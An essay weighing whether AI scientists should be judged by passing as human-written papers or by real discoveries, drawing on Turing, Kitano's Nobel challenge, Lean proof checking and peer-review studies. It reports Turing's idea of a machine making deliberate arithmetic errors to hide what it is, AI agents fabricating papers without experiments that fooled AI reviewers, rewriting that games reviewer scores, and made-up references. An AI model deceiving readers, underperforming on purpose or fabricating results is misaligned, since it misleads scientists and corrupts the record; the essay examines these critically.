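# Can AI Advance Human Knowledge? Real Discovery Versus Papers That Pass as Human

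## Two ways to test an AI researcher

Computer programs have taken part in scientific research since the 1960s, when a group at Stanford University built DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. For most of the time since then, such programs did single jobs in studies that people had planned, such as fitting an equation or screening a list of compounds. Newer systems do more of the work. An AI scientist is a system that carries out several stages of research itself, from hypothesis to test to report. Ross King led the work on Adam, a laboratory robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he reserves the term for systems that also revise their hypotheses when the results come in. In his view, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of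 it) is not an AI scientist just because it writes a research paper.

Two tests for such systems are in use, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same piece of work.

A system passes the indistinguishability test when expert judges cannot tell its research paper from a human's, or when they accept it by the standard they apply to human papers. Suppose the editor of a chemistry journal removes the names from ten manuscripts about catalysts, one of them written by a machine, and sends them to specialists. The machine passes if the specialists pick out its paper no more often than chance, or if they recommend it by their usual standard. Nobody has to run the reaction. The machine can pass even if the catalyst doesn't work, or if chemists have used it for thirty years, as long as the specialists don't notice.

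A system passes the test of advance when its work adds something new, correct and important to what is known. Such work moves the frontier of knowledge, the boundary between what some research community has established and what none has. Meta-DENDRAL, which extended DENDRAL, is an early candidate. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (2003) recalls that the project led to a 1976 paper in the ordinary chemistry literature. The paper gave a new model of how one family of organic molecules breaks apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts fragments of molecules by mass. He writes that the journal published it because it contributed to the theory of how molecules fragment. The advance was modest, but it did not depend on anyone believing that a human had done the work.

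### Where the tests come from

The indistinguishability test comes from a party game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with one that an experiment could settle. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

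A machine playing this game has to resemble a person, which sometimes means performing worse. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. He also concedes that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so failing the game proves little about whether a machine can think. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass.

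Feigenbaum adapted Turing's game to test the quality of a machine's reasoning in three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. He worried that Turing's version would fail a machine that matched Einstein at physical theory but handled everyday language badly. In each test, the human player and the judge work in the same field and belong to the US National Academies, which elect leading scientists, engineers and physicians. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may limit the conversation to the field's technical jargon so that small talk does not decide the result. The machine passes if the judge in one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human.

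Feigenbaum noticed that a computer well beyond human level would fail his test by doing better science than the human player. It would be easy to identify because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had reached and that stood up to questioning.

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, combined the two ideas in one goal. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, he first posed his challenge in 2016. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) describes it more fully as developing, by 2050, AI scientists that do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize. Kitano uses the prize as a symbol of the level he has in mind.

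Kitano's wording contains both tests. He wants science "indistinguishable from the quality of that performed by the best human scientists", and in the same sentence he wants some of the discoveries to merit a Nobel Prize. He imagines a developer giving an AI scientist a false identity, including a researcher ID number, and he would count the challenge as practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about mistaking a machine for a person. This is Turing's game with the committee as interrogator. Elsewhere in the paper, he asks for a continuous flow of discoveries from a system that outperforms the best human scientists, and he rules out both rediscovering known results and mimicking human thought. By Feigenbaum's reasoning, a judge could distinguish such a system from a human scientist.

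Kitano asks whether the machine will be indistinguishable from a top scientist, and so probably pass Feigenbaum's test, or will show patterns of discovery unlike those of human scientists. He does not settle the question, but he hopes for an "alternative form" of science. Scientific American reported that people at the challenge's meetings were still discussing the question in October 2025.

For King, who helps to organise the challenge, the goal is to make discoveries that survive experiment, observation, replication or formal proof, not to imitate a scientist's conversation. He does not require an actual medal, which is sensible given how slowly medals arrive. The science prizes of 2026 went to work on controlling nerve cells with light, on detecting neutrinos from space under the South Pole, and on a reaction that amplifies the handedness of molecules. Shoba (2026) points out in *The 2026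 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that all three had waited two to four decades. At that pace, a machine could make a prize-worthy discovery today and not receive the prize until after Kitano's deadline.

### Seven criteria for a machine discovery

King names seven things to look for before anyone declares the challenge met. They work just as well for smaller claims.

1. Genuine novelty: nobody had the substantive idea before, and a search of papers, preprints, patents, databases and the system's own sources bears this out.
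2. Causal machine contribution: the system supplied the decisive idea, and the discovery would probably not have happened without it.
3. Documented autonomy: a full record shows which decisions people made and which the system made, from the choice of problem to the final interpretation.
4. Compelling evidence: experiment, observation or proof supports the claim as broadly as the paper states it, and approval from another language model does not count.
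5. Independent verification: the result holds up when others replicate the experiment or check the proof.
6. Faithful communication: the report includes the limitations, and its explanation matches the evidence and reasoning that actually led to the result.
7. Repeatability: the system succeeds on more than one problem, so that a single striking demonstration is not enough.

Importance is not one of the seven because the challenge already demands Nobel-quality discoveries. King treats significance as a separate dimension, which independent experts would assess along with the work's later effects.

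The criteria about machine contribution and autonomy determine who made a discovery, not whether there was one. If a human collaborator had the decisive idea, knowledge still advanced, though the case tells us less about AI. King also separates autonomy from merit. He grades systems from level 0, an ordinary computational tool, to level 5, a system that picks important problems and pursues them without human intervention. At level 3, a system runs and interprets its own experiments on a question that people have set. He points out that important discoveries can come from systems at level 3, and that the work of a level 5 system can still be trivial or wrong.

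### New to whom?

Turing knew the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what a teacher had planted. The objection is hard to settle partly because "new" has two meanings, which the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes in *Computer Models of Creativity*. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the person who produced it, and historically novel if nobody else has had it before either. A student who works out a known theorem unaided has been creative in the psychological sense but has added nothing to mathematics.

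Many early discovery programs were in the student's position. BACON, a program of the 1980s, rediscovered well-known scientific laws by finding equations that fitted numerical data. Boden classes such work as psychological novelty only. She contrasts it with a program whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip won a patent, which requires an invention that is not obvious to a skilled person.

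The test of advance requires historical novelty, though not every ingredient has to be new. King cites Don Swanson, who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through separate research on blood thickness. No publication had connected the two. With language models, the harder problem is ruling out recall, because the answer to a "rediscovery" may be in the training data. King therefore puts most weight on unsolved problems, with the question, the available information and the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the result.

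### How researchers check a result

Most research papers go through peer review, in which a few specialists advise an editor to publish the manuscript, ask for changes or turn it down. They work mainly from the text and seldom repeat the experiments. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who says that a journal judges two separate things about a mathematics paper, whether it is correct and whether it is interesting. A reviewer can miss an error that the prose hides well, so it helps to have an independent check, which tests whether a result is right without relying on how the paper reads.

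In the experimental sciences, the main independent check is replication, in which another group repeats the experiment to see whether it gets the same result. How much this proves depends on how much the other group changes. King distinguishes repeatability, getting the same result with the same hardware and software, from reproducibility, getting it at other sites with different instruments, operators, materials and methods of analysis. (In his seven criteria, "repeatability" has a broader meaning, success on several problems.) A faulty instrument can give the same wrong answer every time. King also notes that ten papers analysing one data set are not ten independent confirmations. A failed replication can also mislead, because published instructions are often vague. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate a culture "overnight", which could mean twelve hours or twenty-four,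 and the difference can change the result.

Mathematicians have a stricter check. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The author states the theorem in Lean and then gives a proof that rests on basic rules and earlier theorems, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows. Lean eases what the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result they build on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. They can safely build on a proof that the kernel accepts, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

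A few things still need attention around the kernel. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) works through four of them for the AI-assisted proof of that famous conjecture about prime numbers:

- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
- The code has to compile without errors.
- It has to prove that exact statement, and not a similar-looking one.
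- The proof has to be valid, which several separately written checkers can confirm.

The list comes from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had published it nine days earlier, according to the German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026). Sutherland (2026) also checked which axioms the proof uses in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, because an extra axiom could make almost anything provable. He found only Lean's three standard axioms.

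All of this concerns correctness, and mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem matters. Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which nobody would call interesting.

### Knowledge and understanding

Knowing that something is so requires a true claim and good grounds for believing it. A Lean check can supply those grounds even when nobody has followed the argument. Understanding also requires grasping why the claim is true, well enough to explain it and use it elsewhere. For example, when the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, KIberblick observed that nobody had yet understood it.

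To test for understanding, Turing pointed to the oral examination, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". King prefers a standard from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, that people given a machine's explanation should perform better than they could by studying the data alone. A program met that standard in a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given the definition the program had learned from the same kind of examples.

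## Why passing as a human paper is the weaker test

A research paper reports work such as experiments, data analysis or attempts at a proof. Judging whether the paper advances knowledge requires examining that work, but the indistinguishability test covers only the report. When people wrote all papers, the report was a fair guide to the work because it was hard to write a convincing paper without doing the research, but language models have made that much easier.

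### Why a paper's appearance was worth something

A paper's convincing appearance is evidence of a real result when that appearance is hard to fake. Suppose any researcher would work up to six months for an accepted paper. Someone with a real result needs four months to write it up properly, and someone without one needs ten months to fake something equally convincing. Only the researcher with the result will bother, so an editor who sees a convincing paper can infer that the result is real. Now suppose a language model cuts both times to a week. Both researchers submit, and the editor can't tell from the polish which of them has a real result.

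The economist Michael Spence worked out the general version of this reasoning in 1973, and *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) builds it into a mathematical model of peer review. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, roughly how ambitious it is, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine it. As papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can more easily imitate ambitious ones. The editor can respond by requiring broader papers, but these take longer to review, and eventually no finite supply of reviewer time is enough. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions.

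Achim also runs the model with an editor who can see quality directly. In that version, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge. So the harm in the model comes from having to judge research by something weaker researchers can copy.

Reviewers have long relied on surface signs of quality. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the traditional paper a "proof of work" because reviewers took clear prose as evidence of clear thought and thorough description as evidence of thorough method. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a similar sign in mathematics, the "smell" of a proof, which is the impression an expert forms well before checking the individual steps. Smell has worked reasonably well because mathematicians with good intuition mostly make fixable errors, while people without it tend to leave visible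 signs of trouble. Referees also rely on it more as proofs grow past a hundred pages and become onerous to check line by line.

AI can make writing faster and better even when the writer has discovered nothing new. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a randomised experiment on short professional writing tasks, in which access to ChatGPT cut the time needed by 40 per cent and raised the assessed quality by 18 per cent.

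There is also evidence that good prose is no longer a reliable sign of a paper's merit. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares manuscripts from three online repositories. Among those written without a language model, manuscripts with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a peer-reviewed venue. Among those written with one, manuscripts with more complex writing were less likely to be. The study uses peer review as its measure of merit, though, so the result is also mildly reassuring about reviewers, since they weren't rewarding elaborate prose in the AI-assisted papers.

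### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from an observation about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is useful because it usually moves together with something people care about. Someone who tries hard to raise only the measure will find ways to do it without improving what people care about.

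The mathematician Terence Tao applies the law to his own field in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He points out that the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Whoever solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people then studied, taught and used elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and trust that the other goals would advance too.

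Tao gives a technical and a commercial reason why AI is especially likely to break such a link. He calls generative AI "ungrounded" because it optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output and not for the property that the output is supposed to indicate. That makes it unusually good at producing the appearance without the property. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. Both reasons apply to an accepted paper, since a model can learn its familiar form from millions of examples and its acceptance makes a good announcement.

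The technical reason needs a qualification, because developers can also train a model against a proof checker, which is a target much closer to the substance of the work. But the law still applies. Klowden and Tao warn that a system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which are valid and well presented but give little insight into the surrounding mathematics. That loss of insight is less serious than a loss of truth would be.

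Too much polish can also remove information that readers used. Tao notes that the hard parts of a human proof tend to show: the author apologises, proves one lemma with unusual care or changes the notation. Readers can then see where to slow down. A heavily polished AI proof may make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

A paper can most easily pass on appearance rather than substance when the reviewer is also a language model. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model rewrite papers and found that this could significantly raise their scores from AI reviewers, although the scientific results had not changed. They call this "paper laundering". *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study called BadScientist, in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. AI review systems accepted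 as many as 82 per cent of them, though that was the study's highest rate, not a typical one. We can't tell from either experiment how often the same papers would fool human reviewers.

### Two kinds of error

A test of whether a paper passes as human work can accept a paper that contributes nothing and reject one that advances knowledge. There are real cases of every combination of passing or failing the test and advancing knowledge or not.

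| | Advances knowledge | Does not advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as a normal human paper** | The 1976 chemistry paper from the Meta-DENDRAL project | An essay of deliberate nonsense in a cultural studies journal (1996); randomly generated papers in published proceedings (from 2005) |
| **Does not pass** | The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A randomly generated paper that a conference rejected (2005) |

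Humans wrote both the report of the Meta-DENDRAL result and the 1996 essay, so neither is strictly a case of a machine passing as a human. They are in the top row because editors applied their ordinary standard and accepted both.

The physicist Alan Sokal sent the journal *Social Text* an article claiming that quantum gravity has progressive political implications, and the journal printed it. He then explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he had wanted to know whether the editors would publish nonsense if it sounded good and flattered their preconceptions. For example, he had compared the axiom of equality in set theory to equality in feminist politics, though the axiom states only that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. Sokal intended any undergraduate in physics or mathematics to see the joke, but the editors did not consult anyone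 who knew the subject.

This was one trial at one journal, and Sokal admitted that it was uncontrolled, but it started a useful argument about what reviewers can be expected to catch. The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that publishing depends on trust, which Sokal had abused. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel answer him in a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They agree that a referee has to trust an experimenter's account of what happened in the laboratory. But Sokal's essay reported no experiment. All of its reasoning was on the page, where any competent reader could have seen that it was absurd.

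Their distinction matters for machine papers. A physicist could have caught Sokal's hoax just by reading it, but a reader can't tell whether a system really ran the experiment it describes if the invented numbers are plausible enough. The fabricated papers in BadScientist contain invented results of this kind.

The randomly generated papers came from SCIgen, a program that three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote in 2005. According to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, it uses a hand-written grammar, a set of rules for filling sentence templates with jargon, and was designed for "amusement, rather than coherence". The students sent two of its papers to a conference with a reputation for low standards, which accepted one. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* reports that the conference took that paper as a non-reviewed submission,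 although people often tell this as a story about fooled reviewers.

Worse, other people later began using SCIgen in earnest, and two large publishers, IEEE and Springer, had to remove more than 120 papers it had generated. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* reports that a later search found 243 at 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, and they were still offering the other 197 without any warning. Some of the fake papers contained genuine references, which inflated the citation counts of real articles. The study estimates that SCIgen generated only about 75 in every million computing papers. These papers could pass only if nobody read them carefully, because SCIgen's text, unlike most text from a language model, makes no sense.

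The opposite error, rejecting a real advance, is easiest to see in mathematics. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of millions of lines of Lean code, with no paper in ordinary language. A referee judging by form would have much preferred a rival human-written attempt from the same month, which ran to under 1,000 pages.

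Klowden and Tao recall that the computer-assisted proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were controversial at first because nobody could practically check them by hand. Mathematicians settled the matter by asking authors to supply code that others could run and to separate the computations from the conceptual argument, rather than by making such proofs look more traditional.

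People can also make advances that don't take the form of a conventional paper. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) recalls that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition. Gangloff suggests that mathematicians valued proof so highly because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition. If so, the traditional form of a paper was partly a way to check results, and it matters less when they can be checked another way.

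### What happens when submissions multiply

A reviewer who judges most papers correctly can still accept more wrong papers than right ones.

Suppose that researchers submit 1,000 papers, of which 100 are advances. Reviewers accept 80 per cent of the advances and 20 per cent of the rest. They therefore accept 80 advances and 180 other papers, so 31 per cent of the accepted papers are advances. Machines then submit another 4,000 papers, of which 1 per cent are advances, and the reviewers accept them at the same rates as before.

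| Submissions | Papers | Advances | Accepted advances | Other accepted papers | Advances among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Machine | 4,000 | 40 | 32 | 792 | 4% |
| Together | 5,000 | 140 | 112 | 972 | 10% |

The reviewers are no worse, and the literature now contains 32 more advances than before, so a reader with unlimited time would be better off. But a reader with time for only 100 accepted papers now finds about 10 advances, down from about 31.

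In general, if a share $p$ of submissions are advances, and reviewers accept advances at rate $a$ and other papers at rate $b$, then the share of advances among accepted papers is

$$\frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

The machine papers lower $p$, the share of submitted papers that are advances, from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. To bring the share of advances among accepted papers back to 31 per cent, reviewers would have to cut $b$, the share of empty papers they accept, from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent while reading five times as many papers. Goodhart's law suggests that $b$ will rise instead. If machines learned to imitate the look of a paper so well that reviewers accepted 40 per cent of the machines' empty papers, only 6 per cent of accepted papers would be advances.

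Real reviewers are inconsistent too, though somewhat less so than the invented reviewers in the example. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that sent 882 papers to two independent committees each. The other committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that one committee accepted, and accepted 14.9 per cent of those it rejected. Two independent committees of the invented reviewers, judging the original 1,000 papers, would produce figures of 62 and 22 per cent.

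The fivefold jump in submissions is much further from present reality. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20 per cent from 2024 to 2025, to more than 4.2 million. No one knows what share of machine papers are advances, so the example illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

Readers would change their behaviour in such a flood, and Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what they might do. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. Say that using a correct result gains the reader 1, using a wrong one loses 2, and checking a paper loses 0.2 whether or not it is correct. The reader then does best to ignore authors with a reputation below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. If checking loses 0.5 instead, only authors between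 0.5 and 0.75 are worth checking, and the range disappears when the loss reaches two-thirds.

When papers take less effort to write, more of them compete for the same attention, which makes checking harder. In Kuhle's model, as the effort of writing falls towards zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers rely on the author's name alone. Work by a new AI system or an unknown mathematician would then go unread, however good it was. The process reverses if technology reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, which is a good argument for tools like Lean.

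### The case for the indistinguishability test

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), who built a system called The AI Scientist, suggest in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that blind peer review is perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of its work. They have a point about fairness, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a paper came from a machine can't mark it down for that. Names matter a lot in review. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, and 65 per cent when it carried only a junior co-author's. Hiding the author is worth doing in any assessment, including one that asks whether the work is an advance.

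A stronger argument is that some fields have no test other than expert judgment. Moral philosophy has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, and historians can't rerun the French Revolution to test an explanation of it. If experts in such a field accept a machine's essay, it is hard to say what other check remains.

But experts can judge whether an essay reads like the work of a competent colleague separately from whether its argument is sound and new. Sokal's editors never got a competent answer to the second question. Kostakos proposes a way to keep the two apart. Reviewers would read a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the project is worthwhile and the approach convincing, while AI models recomputed the statistics and reran the code from an appendix. Where the contribution is the prose itself, the whole essay would go into the appendix, and the brief would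 state what it argues and why that matters. Nobody has tested the proposal, which Kostakos calls a provocation. Even if it worked, the two tests would be harder to separate in philosophy than in chemistry, because in philosophy both would end in an expert's opinion.

Most human papers don't advance knowledge much either, so defenders can say it is unfair to demand more of a machine. That is a good reason to call a machine that passes "as good as a typical author", but it doesn't show that the machine adds to knowledge. The fair response is to apply the same test to human papers. Routine human papers also often have other benefits. Tao's list of the goals of mathematics includes training the next generation and sustaining a community, and a graduate student's unremarkable first paper can serve both. An unremarkable machine paper doesn't train anyone, and there may be thousands of them.

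The most practical argument for relying on reviewers is speed. They reach a verdict in months, while a paper's importance can take decades to show, as the long delays before Nobel Prizes illustrate. Reviewers' verdicts would be very useful if they predicted that importance.

Reviewers' scores predict a paper's later citations mainly at the bottom of the range. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a margin of error about as large). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, those with better scores did get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about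 half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

Citations are a rough measure of importance, and accepted papers all have fairly high review scores, so any correlation between scores and citations is harder to detect among them. Still, there is better early evidence of an advance than review scores. An independent check can often settle whether a result is correct, and a literature search can often settle whether it is new, long before anyone can judge its importance.

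### When passing is still informative

Passing is stronger evidence when the test is harder to fake. One way to make it harder is to question the author. Klowden and Tao think that the ability to explain and defend one's work still distinguishes human work from AI output, although they expect that future systems may manage this too. Tao thinks authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Reviewers can also ask for the code and data and rerun the analysis, which makes the review a partial independent check.

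Rejection can also be informative if the reviewers object to the paper's substance. A missing control group, for example, is a flaw no matter who wrote the paper. The objection that a paper "doesn't read like mathematics" is less informative because it concerns style and would have applied to the Riemann proof too.

Finally, a pass means little unless we know how many papers the system submitted. Tao complains that people announce AI successes but not failures, and that developers often leave out the number of attempts. When reviewers are noisy, submitting more papers makes an acceptance more likely. The hypothetical reviewers above accept one empty paper in five, so a system that sends them ten such papers has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

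## AI papers before human reviewers

The first experiments on whether people can recognise machine-written science used short texts. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, which first appeared in 2022, four reviewers read a mixture of real medical abstracts and ones written by ChatGPT, without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 68 per cent of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the real ones. They therefore accepted about a third of ChatGPT's abstracts as real, although there was no research behind them.

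In a 2023 experiment, participants saw several answers to each of ten philosophical questions, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the rest by GPT-3, an early large language model, and tried to pick out Dennett's. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than his. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants were near chance.

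More recent results are closer to chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German student theses. They recognised 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

None of these experiments required the machine to do any research. For that, it needs a field where it can run its own experiments.

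### The AI Scientist

Machine learning is such a field, because its experiments are computer programs. The Tokyo company Sakana AI worked with university researchers in Canada and Britain on The AI Scientist, which turns a broad topic in machine learning into a finished paper. It has four phases:

1. Ideas. The system generates research proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of papers and discards proposals that are too similar to existing work.
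2. Experiments. It writes and runs many versions of the code, arranged as a branching tree. If a version crashes, the system may try to repair it, and if a version works, the system may build on it. The work moves from a rough prototype through tuning to the main experiments, and then to ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising version as the start of the next.
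3. Writing. It fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs, and searches for papers to cite. A model that can read images checks that the figures match their captions.
4. Review. A separate program scores the manuscript.

A run usually takes between several hours and a little over fifteen.

Yamada and colleagues tested the system on a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and it is easier to get a paper into. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three AI-written papers, which were among the 43 the workshop reviewed. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written, but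 not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6, which put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper. They didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for such work. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

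People chose the papers but did not edit them. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the code ran and did what the idea required. They say the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but among others and at greater cost. That is a fair answer to who wrote the papers, but it doesn't tell us how often the system writes one this good, which anyone would need to know before relying on it.

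The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would average about two acceptances and have a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The team had one of its three papers accepted, which is slightly worse, though with so few papers the difference could easily be luck. The team also reviewed the papers itself and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

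The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop but is hard to assess. A method can fail because the idea behind it is wrong or because the code has a bug, and a reader often can't tell which from the text. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementation among the system's common faults, along with underdeveloped ideas, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

### The Automated Reviewer

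*Nature* published the full account of the system in 2026. Much of what that account adds to the workshop result depends on the Automated Reviewer, a program that uses a language model to write five reviews under the NeurIPS conference's guidelines and combine them into one decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with real ones at ICLR, and used the paired committees of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as a human benchmark.

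| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the human decision rejected | Rejects papers that the human decision accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NeurIPS committee, compared with the other | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The 2025 papers are the better test because the model can't have seen the decisions in training. Sakana AI says the program matches human performance, and its balanced accuracy is as high as a human committee's.

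The program makes very different mistakes from the human committee, though. It is lenient and accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, whereas the committee is strict and rejects about half of the papers the other committee accepted. I expect leniency to do more harm when the task is to screen many weak machine-written papers. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences receive different papers.

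An AI reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system ran on newer language models or got more computing time. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models "a clear scaling law". Better models probably produce better experiments, but Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers can also reward rewriting alone, so some of the improvement may be in the prose.

### Later conferences

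Other systems soon got papers accepted too. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, mention Carl, whose work passed review at an ICLR workshop, and Zochi, which had a paper at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A main conference is a considerably harder test than a workshop, so Zochi's acceptance is better evidence than The AI Scientist's that work involving a machine can reach a high standard. However, human experts had to approve both systems' work before the experiments, before the writing and again at the end, so Zochi's acceptance is weaker evidence that a machine can reach that standard alone.

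The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. Three language models scored all 253, human experts read the best 79 without seeing the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. Everyone knew that the papers were largely machine work, so the results show what experts thought of such papers, not whether they could tell them from human ones.

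Authors had to state how much of the work the AI had done. Papers in which it did at least 95 per cent of every stage made up 23.3 per cent of submissions but only 14.9 per cent of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues think this suggests that better work involved more human help. They may be right, but the gap is only about four accepted papers and could be due to chance. Papers in which the AI did more than half of every stage were about as common among acceptances (55.3 per cent) as among submissions (56.7 per cent).

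The human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative. The references were a simpler problem. An automated search matched every reference in only 111 submissions, about 44 per cent, and flagged at least one possibly made-up reference in each of the rest. Some of the flagged references may be real works that the search missed.

Reviewers at the conference also differed widely in their verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that experiments were unfinished or that the paper included only the favourable results.

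According to *AiraXiv* (2026), another 2025 meeting, the International Conference on AI Scientists, received 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers and accepted 42. A human expert made each final decision after three AI reviews. At least ten of the accepted papers must have been AI-generated, since only 32 of the submissions were human-written.

### Comparisons with human papers

Conferences seldom compare AI papers with human papers on the same subject. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) does, for a system that turns existing ideas and experiment logs into a manuscript. Eleven AI researchers compared the system's versions of 40 papers with the human originals and with the output of other systems. They judged its literature reviews at least as good as the human ones 43 per cent of the time, so the human authors still did somewhat better. Because people had already done the research, the comparison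 tests only the writing.

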